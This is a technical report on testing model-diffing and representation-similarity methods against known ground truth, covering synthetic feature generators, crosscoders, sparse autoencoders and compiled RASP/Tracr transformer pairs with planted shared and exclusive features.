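# Testing model-comparison methods on toy and compiled models with known shared features

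## Comparing two models by their features, and why a known answer is needed

Model comparison, in neural network research, is the study of what two networks have in common internally, rather than how well each performs a task. Two image classifiers may reach the same accuracy by relying on different properties of a picture. A language model may gain or lose concepts when its developer trains it further. Comparing a model with a later version of itself is called model diffing, after the line-by-line diffs programmers use to review changes to software. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was to make safety audits easier by letting a reviewer concentrate on what had changed since the last deployed model.

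Several methods now score or list what two models share. Nobody can check the results against the truth, because no complete list of a trained network's concepts exists. Researchers therefore build small models and put the concepts in themselves.

### Activations, features and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. If a layer produces 256 numbers, they represent each input as a point in a 256-dimensional space. Some of what the network has computed about the input can be read from that point, for example that a text is in French or that a picture contains a dog. A property of the input represented this way is called a feature.

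Making that definition exact is hard. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that people can understand. They leaned towards a third definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but conceded that it was slightly circular. Tests with known answers avoid this difficulty because whoever builds the model decides its features. From here on, "feature" means a property planted in this way, not a unit that a tool has learned.

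Most comparison methods assume that each feature has a direction in activation space. The activations are then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature on the current input: h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …, where f is a value and w is a direction. Planted models are built to satisfy this assumption. In language models it is a hypothesis with considerable support, though some features don't fit it neatly, such as the months of the year, which lie on a circle.

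### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If a layer has two activations, each feature can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. At most two arrows can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the most even arrangement of three features, in which arrows of length 1 are 120° apart.

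To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of the activations with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the activations extend along it. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The reading along its own arrow is 1, and the reading along each of the other two is −½. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes the interference and gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

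When features 1 and 2 are both active at value 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into zero, which leaves the correct two features at half strength. When all three features are active at equal values, the arrows cancel and the activations are zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features by reading them. The arrangement is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. If each is active independently on one input in twenty, all three are active together on one input in 8,000.

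The inner products between the arrows form a table called the Gram matrix, which shows how the model has packed its features. Here the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else.

Papers differ on what else superposition requires. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the activations be a linear function of the features and that there be fewer dimensions than features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The difference matters when building a test, because a thousand unrelated, constantly active features encoded linearly in ten dimensions satisfy the looser definition but fail the stricter one, since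 no decoder can recover their values accurately.

A rotated orthogonal code is easy to mistake for superposition. If two features are assigned to two neurons, one each, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues point out that this code isn't superposition under the stricter definition. It isn't under the looser one either, because there are as many dimensions as features. Since mixed responses don't prove that a test model is in superposition, the builder has to check the Gram matrix of the feature directions.

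### Three families of comparison method

Similarity indices reduce the comparison to one number. A researcher runs both models on the same inputs, records the activations and calculates how alike the two records are. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether pairs of inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same pairwise similarities by a different calculation, and linear regression measures how well one model's activations predict the other's. None of these methods identifies individual features. Liu and colleagues prove that all three scores depend both on which features a model represents and on how it packs them into its activations, so two models with identical features can score below two that share only some.

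Dictionary matching first tries to recover each model's features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the model's recorded activations. The SAE reconstructs each activation vector using only a few of its many units, which are called latents. Each latent has a direction and a pattern of activity, and the latents and their directions together form the dictionary. To compare two models, a researcher trains one SAE on each and pairs up the latents, either by direction or by how closely their activity agrees. A latent without a partner may correspond to something that only one model represents.

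A latent that appears in only one model's dictionary is only a candidate for an exclusive feature, because training starts from random values and can produce different latents each time. As a control, Shi and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starts. Of the latents in the first, 94% had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). At that threshold, about 6% of latents would look exclusive even when a model is compared with itself.

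A crosscoder needs no pairing step because it is a single sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. It has one shared set of latents and a separate decoder for each model, so every latent has two decoder vectors. Each latent is labelled shared or exclusive based on its relative decoder norm, which is the length of its decoder vector in one model divided by the sum of its lengths in both. A value near ½ suggests a shared feature, and a value near 0 or 1 suggests an exclusive one. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared.

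Researchers have to judge how close to 0 is close enough. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) defines a latent as strictly exclusive to one model if its decoder vector for the other model has a length of exactly zero. Ordinary crosscoders almost never produce an exact zero, so researchers pick the most extreme latents after training. Even an exact zero wouldn't show that the other model lacks the feature, because it describes only the crosscoder.

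### Three meanings of "shared"

Saying that two models share a feature can mean that both store it, that it points in the same direction in both, or that it is active on the same inputs in both. The methods above differ in which of these they measure.

Even whether a feature is present in a model depends on how one reads the activations. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. A linear reading accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become. A reading with a ReLU accounts for nearly all of it once they are rare enough. Someone who tried only the linear reading might well report that one model lacked the feature.

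Comparing feature directions across two models has a clear meaning only if the models share coordinates, as a model and its fine-tuned copy roughly do. In models trained separately, features can point in the same direction by chance. Elhage and colleagues note that in some layers one could apply a random linear transformation to the activations and undo it in the next set of weights. The model would compute exactly what it did before, but its feature directions would be different. The angles between features could change too, because the transformation need not be a rotation.

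In the three-feature example, suppose model A keeps its features at 120°, while model B puts features 1 and 2 in opposite directions along one line and feature 3 on a perpendicular line. Both models store the same three features, and each feature is active on the same inputs in both. If the features are independent and equally variable, the formula Liu and colleagues derive for CKA gives this pair a score of about 0.84 instead of 1.

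A crosscoder treats features as the same if they are active on the same data points. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, by Yun and colleagues, that identified features across the layers of a model by direction. Matching by activity allows the direction to differ, but it can also merge distinct features. If model A has one exclusive feature and model B has another, and the two are always active together, a single latent can reconstruct both, and its decoder norms will make it look shared. Conversely, a shared feature may well come out as two latents if it is active on every dog in one model but only on photographs of dogs in the other.

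From here on, a shared feature is a planted feature present in both models, and an exclusive feature is one present in only one. A shared feature need not have the same direction or the same activity in both models.

### Why real models cannot settle the question

The Claude comparison left a question of this kind unresolved. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but had not investigated this closely. Some of these latents may also have fused two unrelated features, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations. The exclusive latents were no easier to judge, as most had no immediate interpretation. Shi and colleagues report that later work traced some of such apparent exclusivity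 to the crosscoder's training objective, without estimating how much.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, say it is hard to measure whether sparse autoencoders succeed on even one model because the true features are poorly known. Researchers fall back on indirect signs, such as how accurately a dictionary rebuilds the activations, and these can mislead badly. In one test that Shi and colleagues describe, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. Two common designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a latent within a cosine of 0.8. Another design, in a setting of the same type, recovered 99.9% of the planted directions, so the task was possible. Recovery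 could be measured in these tests only because the planted directions were known.

A builder who plants the features knows which models contain each one, its direction in each model, and how strongly it is active on every input. The builder can therefore score a method by counting the shared features it missed and the exclusive features it wrongly labeled as shared. If the small model is itself trained, training may drop a feature that is present in the data, so the builder has to check the length of the feature's vector in the model, which is about 1 if the model stores the feature and about 0 if not.

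A test on planted features shows how well a method works for the features that the builder chose. Features in real models may be rarer, more correlated, or not single directions, so success on the test applies to real models only to the extent that the planted features resemble real ones. If a method fails the test, the failure needs an explanation before anyone relies on the method elsewhere.

### The two origins in 2022

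Elhage and colleagues built their toy models to demonstrate that superposition happens at all. Because they had no ground truth for features, they made synthetic data in which each example was a list of feature values. Each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the list into a narrower layer and then reconstructed it, with a ReLU at the end. With five features, two dimensions and features that were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers thought it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

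Later that year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) used the idea to test a recovery method in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the company Conjecture. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, without using a network, and combined about five of them to make each artificial activation vector. Some features appeared more often than others, and some were correlated. A sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors learned directions close to the original ones, which slightly surprised the authors. The sparsity penalty had to fall within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. When it was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly. Dictionaries up to eight times the necessary size still recovered nearly all the features.

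Results on a language model of 31 million parameters looked different enough that the authors called for further experiments before drawing conclusions. The model had no planted directions to check against, so one substitute they used was to compare dictionaries of different sizes with each other, reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. A case from Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, has since cast doubt on this reasoning. It has only two true features, yet a dictionary of 1,000 latents did better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two latents. Two dictionaries may therefore agree because the objective rewards the same error in both.

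## Building a pair of synthetic models with chosen shared features

In the simplest pair of synthetic models, each "model" is just a set of feature directions, with no network. A program sets which features are active on an imaginary input and how strongly, then turns that list into one activation vector for model A and another for model B. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken published a detailed generator of this kind in February 2026, in an appendix to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They adapted it from Conjecture's 2022 generator. Conjecture's code is proprietary, but *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* comes with public code for the toy-model experiments.

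The builder chooses the features, assigns each to one or both models, gives them directions, decides how often each is active and how often they are active together, and adds noise. Each decision makes the test easier for some comparison methods and harder for others.

### Dividing the features

Jiralerspong and Bricken start with 2,048 features and make 5% of them exclusive, half to each model. That gives about 51 features exclusive to model A, 51 exclusive to model B and 1,946 shared. Each feature is only a position in a list, with no content.

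Liu and colleagues describe such a division by an overlap ratio, which for models of equal size is the number of shared features divided by the number of features in each model. Here it is 1,946 out of 1,997, or 0.97. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on preliminary work at Anthropic, describes one test with 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, a ratio of 0.80. Another test used 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, a ratio of 0.83.

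At a ratio of 0.97, a method that called every feature shared would correctly label about 95% of them, so the builder has to score the exclusive features separately. The exclusive features also account for only about 2.5% of the variance in each model's activations, so a similarity index has little to detect. Testing whether an index tracks the amount of sharing requires a series of pairs that share different amounts. Liu and colleagues made a series in which the amount of sharing runs from 0, where the models have nothing in common, to 1. In each model, they set the direction of every missing feature to zero.

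The number of features also has to suit the size of the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave a crosscoder 4,096 latents for 450 features in one test and 1,024 latents for 700 features in the other. Only in the second test were latents scarce enough for shared and exclusive features to compete for them. The researchers believe this competition also happens in real models.

### Giving the features directions

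For model A, the 2026 generator gives each feature a random direction by drawing 256 normally distributed numbers and scaling the resulting vector to length 1. Two such directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically about 1/16 above or below zero. But the model has eight features per dimension, so each feature overlaps slightly with many others.

Jiralerspong and Bricken imitate the difference between two architectures with an affine map, which combines a matrix with a shift. The map turns the direction c of a feature in model A into s(Mc + t) in model B. M is a random 256 by 256 matrix whose entries have a variance of 0.25, t is a random shift whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.1, and s is a scalar that keeps the median length of the directions unchanged.

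Under this map, a shared feature's direction in B is no closer to its own direction in A than to that of an unrelated feature, so a method has to match features by their activity. The map barely changes the features' lengths, which typically differ from the median by about 4%. This helps crosscoders because a latent that fits a shared feature correctly will have a relative decoder norm very close to ½. If the builder made a shared feature four times as long in A as in B, a perfect latent would have a relative decoder norm of 0.8 and might be mistaken for one exclusive to A.

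The map M also keeps the packing of features in B related to their packing in A. Because M isn't a rotation, it changes the overlaps between features, but only by random amounts about as large as the overlaps themselves. Apart from the shift and the exclusive features, B's activations are A's multiplied by a matrix, and linear regression can be used to find such a matrix.

Liu and colleagues instead drew each model's directions independently, which they call a worst case for alignment. For 2,048 features in 256 dimensions, all shared, independent and equally variable, their formulas give a CKA of about 0.11 when the directions are drawn independently, and regression explains about one-eighth of the variance. For a pair related by the 2026 map, the same formulas give a CKA of roughly 0.7, and regression explains more than nine-tenths of the variance. Testing regression only on the 2026 generator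 would therefore overstate its performance.

The shift applies to the feature directions rather than to the finished activations, so B's activations contain one copy of the shift for every active feature, multiplied by that feature's strength. This gives model B a direction, absent from model A, that tracks total feature activity. A crosscoder with too few latents could well use one for this direction, and that latent would look exclusive to B. Setting the shift to zero avoids this.

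A random map changes the shared directions too much to imitate a model and its fine-tuned copy. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues rotated the directions instead. As they increased the rotation, the cosines between a latent's two decoder vectors spread further below 1. Matching features by direction works while the rotation is small, so the builder can increase the angle until the method fails.

### Choosing how often and how jointly features are active

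The 2026 generator next gives every feature a probability of being active. It draws a normally distributed number for each feature, with the numbers correlated through ten hidden factors, and converts each number to a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies these values by a weight that decays along a random ordering of the features, which makes the last feature about eight times rarer than the first, other things being equal. Finally, it rescales the probabilities to add up to the intended number of active features and sets a minimum of 1 in 10,000.

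Rare features are harder for any method that learns from data, because there are fewer examples of them. The random ordering keeps rarity separate from exclusivity. If frequency decayed along the original list, where the exclusive features might all come last, a method that missed features because they were rare would appear to miss them because they were exclusive.

The appendix is inconsistent about how many features are active at once. Its text gives a default of 5, while its parameter table gives one hundredth of the number of features, which is about 20. The appendix presents the table as the values used, so 20 is more likely. With 5 active features, about 78% of the generated pairs contain no exclusive feature, compared with about 36% with 20. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 800 million pairs, so even with 5 active features, an exclusive feature of average frequency would be active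 about two million times. A smaller experiment could easily have too few examples of exclusive features.

Neither setting makes recovery impossible in principle. Liu and colleagues use a rule from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. Under this rule, k active features out of n need on the order of k ln(n/k) dimensions, which is about 30 for 5 active features and 94 for 20. The models have 256 dimensions.

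Controlling how often features are active together takes more care. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that their features have correlated activity, but in the order of steps given in the appendix, the generator makes the correlated draw before it loops over data points. The draw therefore affects only how often each feature is active. With those probabilities fixed, the generator samples each feature independently, so two features are active together no more often than expected by chance.

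To make features activate together, the generator must make a new correlated draw for every data point. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes the Conjecture recipe this way. The correlation table must stay the same for all data points, as Conjecture specifies, or the correlations will average out. The builder can check the finished data by counting how often two features are active on the same input. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of inputs should coincide on about one input in 10,000, so a much higher count shows that they are correlated.

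A simpler way to make features activate together is to group them. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, divided 512 features into 12 groups. For each data point they picked one group and activated a few of its features, so features from different groups were never active together.

Their numbers also conflict. Each data point has 3 active features according to the formula but 36 (3 from each of the 12 groups) according to the text. They allowed their sparse autoencoders 36 active latents, which is 33 more than needed if the formula is right. If the text is right, all 12 groups contribute to every data point, so the grouping does not make any features tend to occur together.

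Such a discrepancy can change the outcome of a test. In synthetic experiments with correlated features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder with too few active latents mixes parts of several features into one latent, which improves its reconstruction of the activations. Features that are active together therefore make dictionary matching harder, especially if the experimenter based the number of active latents on a wrong figure. They can also lead a crosscoder to merge a feature exclusive to A with one exclusive to B, an error that tests with independent features are unlikely to reveal.

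### Setting the strengths and adding noise

For each pair of activation vectors, the generator selects the active features and gives each a random strength between 0 and 1. Suppose a shared feature is active at 0.8, a feature exclusive to A at 0.3 and a feature exclusive to B at 0.5. Model A's activation vector is then 0.8 times the shared feature's direction in A plus 0.3 times the direction of A's exclusive feature. Model B's is 0.8 times the shared feature's direction in B plus 0.5 times the direction of B's exclusive feature.

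The generator then adds separate random noise to each model's activations, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every dimension. With five active features, the noise makes up about 1.5% of the activations' average squared length. It can hide only features that are barely active, so noise can't explain a method's failure on these data. More noise would mainly hurt methods that have to detect weak activity. It would also lower any similarity index, because the noise differs between the models.

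A shared feature always has the same strength in both models, which favors every method that matches features by activity. The features also form no hierarchy, so the generator can't be used to test what happens when one dictionary splits a general feature into narrower ones.

### Training small networks instead

A sampled pair gives the builder full control, but no output depends on the activations, so a researcher can't alter a feature and observe the effect. The directions are also random, whereas training arranges them in ways that depend on the data and the objective. Shi and colleagues report that correlated features can form clusters and cycles, and that a quadratic objective favours one large block of overlapping features, while a ReLU network forms smaller shapes. A method might do better or worse on such arrangements than on random directions.

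The alternative is to train two small autoencoders on the same feature values from different random starting weights. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature is active on 10% of inputs, with a value between 0 and 1. The training objective weights the features unequally, with the last counting about one-ninth as much as the first. Each network trains on about ten million inputs.

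The builder knows which features were in the data, but not which ones each network stored. In each network, a feature has a vector of weights, one for each neuron. Longon and colleagues treat a feature as stored if the norm (length) of this vector is about 1, and as shared if the product of its norms in the two networks is at least 1.

They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and it produces odd results. Norms of 0.98 in both networks give a product of 0.96, so the feature fails although both networks have almost certainly stored it. Norms of 0.6 and 1.7 give a product of 1.02, so the feature passes although it is doubtful that the first network has stored it. It is safer to check, for each network separately, whether the norms fall into a high group and a low group.

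The norm can also mislead because these networks apply the ReLU to the neurons, not to the output as in the first models of Elhage and colleagues. When a feature is active alone, the ReLU removes the effect of its negative weights, but those weights still add to the norm. The ReLU also keeps the activations from being an exact sum of feature directions, although most comparison methods assume this. Correlation with the true feature values gives a second check. Longon and colleagues measured it for the neurons and for the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on them, to confirm that the autoencoders had separated the features.

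With 8 neurons, the two networks had few stored features in common, but with 32, both stored nearly all 64. To check whether the networks had arranged their shared features differently, Longon and colleagues matched each neuron in one network to the neuron in the other with the most similar weights on those features. Almost all the best matches had a correlation below 0.5, so the arrangements did differ.

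Training two networks from different starting weights doesn't guarantee that they will arrange their features differently. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store six features in three dimensions and found that an octahedron, with the features in three opposed pairs, was a strong attractor, although training could reach it by a few different routes. If two networks form the same pairs, their Gram matrices will be the same, and the experiment won't test how a comparison method performs when the arrangements differ. The builder needs to compare the arrangements before using the two networks.

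Training two networks on identical data also doesn't let the builder choose which features are exclusive to one network. A feature becomes exclusive only if one network happens to drop it, which is more likely for features of low importance. The builder could choose the exclusive features by giving them zero importance in one network's objective, then checking that their norms in that network are close to zero. This controls which features are shared and which are exclusive, while training still determines their directions.

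Liu and colleagues trained a different kind of pair, which lets the builder check more directly whether each feature is stored. One linear layer compresses the features and a second restores them, and the network then keeps only the k largest outputs, where k is the known number of active features. Different starting weights again led to different arrangements. The builder can measure how accurately the second layer restores each feature. Recovery was accurate until the compressed layer became too narrow. If a comparison method misses a feature that the second layer restores well, the method is at fault.

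Sampled pairs are a sensible starting point because the builder can change one property at a time and find out which one causes a failure. Trained pairs can then show whether the failure also occurs with learned arrangements. A result that appears only in trained pairs is harder to explain, since frequency, importance and direction affect one another during training.

### Making sharing a matter of degree

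In every design so far, a feature is either shared or exclusive, but fine-tuning may produce features that are partly shared. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of a base-model feature that responds when an assistant refuses a request. After fine-tuning, a similar feature might also respond to the wording of the user's request. The two features would be active on many of the same inputs, but not all.

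They built what they call a crude mock-up of this situation by drawing all the features from a common pool and giving each one a co-activation probability. At 1, the feature is always active in both models or in neither, and at 0, it activates independently in each. A simple way to build this is to have the two models share a single random draw with probability q for each feature and data point, and otherwise make separate draws. The correlation between the feature's activity in A and in B then equals q.

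When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on such data, it treated features with low probabilities as exclusive and found matching numbers of them for the two models. The match follows from the design, since each such feature produces one pattern of activity in A and a separate one in B. This may explain why the team kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in real models. Their ordinary toy pairs, with fixed shared and exclusive features, had not reproduced this symmetry.

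Graded sharing is difficult for any method that matches features by activity and then has to classify each one as shared or not shared. It doesn't affect methods that match by direction, as long as the builder keeps the directions alike in both models. The two approaches can therefore give different results for the same feature without either being wrong.

The builder also has to decide when a feature counts as shared. At high values of q, both models clearly contain the feature. When q is near zero, the models respond to different inputs. Because a feature is a property of the input, only the builder's label connects the two, and a crosscoder that reports two exclusive features has described the data correctly. Any cutoff between these extremes is a convention, so plotting how often a method classifies a feature as shared at each value of q is more informative than choosing one.

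## Building a pair of compiled transformers with a shared step

The synthetic models described so far store features but do little with them. In a compiled transformer, later steps use the features to calculate an answer. A programmer writes a short program, and a compiler produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. Two programs that share a line therefore give two models with a known shared step.

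### RASP and Tracr

The programs are written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. RASP has operations that correspond to both.

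Most RASP variables are sequences with one value per position. The two built-in variables, `tokens` and `indices`, hold the input symbols and their positions, counted from 0. An elementwise operation calculates a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. The operation `select` compares every pair of positions and records which positions each one should read from. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the selected positions. Together, `select` and `aggregate` act as one attention head.

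*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name for RASP. The compiler first traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then uses hand-designed blocks to turn each elementwise operation into an MLP and each `select` and `aggregate` pair into an attention head. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers so that every variable is computed before a later step uses it, lays out the space in which the layers exchange information, and fills in the weights.

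A transformer's residual stream is a vector of activations at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions in this stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable and reserved for it in all layers. A numerical variable takes up one dimension. A categorical variable has one for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. Tracr labels every dimension, so the builder knows the direction of each planted feature and its value on every input.

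### Two programs with one line in common

Program 1 is Lindner and colleagues' main example. It marks every "x" in the input and calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Program 2, written for this report in the same style, also marks every "x" but outputs whether the previous token was an "x".

```
# Program 1
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
so_far     = select(indices, indices, <=)
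frac_prevs = aggregate(so_far, is_x)

# Program 2
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
previous   = select(indices, indices, key == query - 1)
prev_is_x  = aggregate(previous, is_x)
```

On the input x a c x, both programs set `is_x` to 1, 0, 0, 1. Program 1 outputs 1, ½, ⅓, ½, and program 2 outputs 0, 1, 0, 0. The first token has no predecessor, so `previous` selects nothing there. For such cases, Tracr puts a marker at the start of every input, and an attention head attends to that marker when no other position qualifies.

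The compiled version of program 1 has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which encode the token, its position, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Program 2 also needs 14 dimensions if it has the same vocabulary and input length.

| Variable | Dimensions | In model 1 | In model 2 | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 12 | yes | yes | shared |
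| `is_x` | 1 | yes | yes | shared |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | yes | no | exclusive to model 1 |
| `prev_is_x` | 1 | no | yes | exclusive to model 2 |

The table assumes that calculated variables are numerical, but Tracr makes variables categorical by default. An attention head can use a categorical variable only if the head never reads from more than one position, so program 1 needs a numerical `is_x`. Program 2 would also compile with a categorical `is_x`, but the variable would then occupy two dimensions instead of one. The builder should therefore declare `is_x` numerical in both programs. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) gives nearly the opposite rule, that Tracr fails when a head averages a numerical variable over several positions. But program 1 does this, and Lindner and colleagues show that it works.

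The correct result also depends on where the researcher records the activations. In both models, the first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP calculates `is_x`, the second attention layer calculates the output, and the second MLP does nothing. The two models hold identical values on every input until the second attention layer, so a correct method should find no exclusive variables before that layer and one in each model after it.

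The selections `so_far` and `previous` also differ, but they exist only as attention patterns, so a method that reads the residual stream can detect them only through their effect on the outputs.

### Rotating the axes

In a freshly compiled model, each coordinate of the residual stream belongs to a single variable. A method could therefore find the shared variables by comparing the two models coordinate by coordinate, but its success would be little evidence of how it would perform on trained models. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes so that the variables no longer line up with individual coordinates.

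The builder draws a random 14 by 14 rotation matrix and multiplies one model's recorded activations by it, which spreads every variable over all the coordinates. If the experiment also changes activations inside the model, the builder has to put the rotation into the weights, so that each layer undoes it when reading from the residual stream and applies it when writing back. The outputs stay exactly the same because Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers that could interfere. The hidden units inside each MLP keep their original axes, so the comparison should use the residual stream.

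Methods that match coordinates or directions fail after rotation, but the CKA score doesn't change. Like the rotated code described earlier, the rotated features aren't in superposition, so testing a method on overlapping features requires compression.

### Compressing the model

Lindner and colleagues compressed their models with a single trained matrix. The matrix projects each layer's output into a smaller residual stream, and its transpose maps the stream back to the original size when a layer reads from it. The researchers froze all other weights and trained the matrix to keep the final output and every layer's output close to those of the original model.

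Reducing program 1 from 14 dimensions to 6 caused almost no loss of accuracy, but reducing it further hurt performance. With 8 dimensions, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for x mostly had their own directions, though `is_x` partly overlapped with the dimension for x. The compression matrix dropped the dimensions for a, b and c, which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives the Gram matrix.

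Compression can change which features are shared. In this example, three features from the table disappear from model 1. A matrix trained for program 2 might drop a different set, so the builder needs to check vector lengths in the same way as for trained autoencoders.

Compression can also change how a model computes its answer, so that it no longer follows the compiled program. Lindner and colleagues compressed a model compiled from a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. The compressed model was almost always correct, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original stored each number's target position as a categorical variable, whereas the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The researchers acknowledge that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth. A builder can check for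 this by comparing layer outputs before and after compression, and can avoid the problem by using rotation alone if superposition isn't needed.

### Shared inputs can hide the shared step

Any two programs over the same vocabulary share their input embeddings, even if they compute different things. Suppose the inputs are four tokens long, with each token equally likely to be a, b, c or x. If we leave out the start marker, the input embeddings account for more than 80% of the variance in each model's final activations. Linear CKA between programs 1 and 2 is about 0.97.

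That score is not strong evidence of a shared step, because CKA falls only to about 0.90 when program 2 is changed to look for "a" instead of "x", which leaves the two programs with no calculated variable in common. If the builder first deletes the twelve input dimensions from both models, the scores are about 0.77 with the shared step and 0.09 without it. The builder has to delete these dimensions before any rotation, while the labels still apply.

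After the first MLP, the variable `is_x` has the same value as the input dimension for x on every token, so a sparse autoencoder can represent both with one latent. A method may then report a shared "x" feature that comes entirely from the inputs. A more complicated property of the token, such as whether it is a vowel, has the same problem, because every function of the current token is a weighted sum of the token dimensions and a linear method can reconstruct it from them. A shared step that depends on other positions is a better choice. For example, both programs could calculate the running fraction of x and then use it differently.

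### Exclusive variables can be predictable

Model 1 never computes `prev_is_x`, the variable exclusive to model 2 that records whether the previous token was x. At the second position, however, `prev_is_x` equals 2 × `frac_prevs` − `is_x`, and model 1 contains both of those variables, so a regression on them would predict `prev_is_x` perfectly. If the tokens are independent, model 1's variables explain half of the variance in `prev_is_x` at the third position, a third at the fourth and about 1% at the hundredth.

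Longer inputs therefore make `prev_is_x` more clearly exclusive, but they also make `frac_prevs` harder to detect, because a running fraction varies less as it covers more tokens. Its variance over 100 positions is about a tenth of its variance over four. The builder can calculate how predictable each exclusive variable is from the other model, and shouldn't count it as an error when a regression finds the predictable part.

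### Testing causes by swapping values

Researchers can use a compiled model to test what a variable does as well as when it is active. The test is an interchange intervention, which *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) defines as running a model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. The program the model was compiled from gives the expected output.

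Suppose both example models run on x a c x, and after the first MLP the researcher replaces `is_x` with its values from x x x x. Program 1 should now output 1 at every position, and program 2 should output 0, 1, 1, 1. If the researcher swaps only the token dimensions instead, neither output changes, because the second attention layer doesn't use them. Intervening this way distinguishes `is_x` from the input dimension that has the same values, which comparing activations alone can't do.

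A researcher can use the same idea to check a crosscoder. If one of its latents supposedly represents `is_x` in both models, changing the activations along its two decoder vectors should change both outputs as the programs predict. Passing this test shows that the latent includes `is_x`, but it may include other things too. For example, a latent that mixed `is_x` with the input dimension for x would also pass, because the extra part has no effect on the outputs.

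Causal tests matter because models with the same outputs can work differently inside. Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random RASP programs and compiled them. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had duplicate code. Such programs could supply pairs that behave identically but share few steps. But Thurnherr and Riesen note that different code may compile to the same weights, so the builder would have to compare the compiled variables.

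### Collections of ready-made models

Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published *TracrBench*, a set of 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. They checked each program and its transformer against an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs. Most programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest use up to 43. The set can be combined into 7,260 pairs, but it was published as single models, so anyone building a pair has to work out from the code what the two programs share.

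Two programs can contain the same line of code without sharing a variable. If one program counts the x's in the original list and the other counts them in a filtered list, the counts can differ on the same input.

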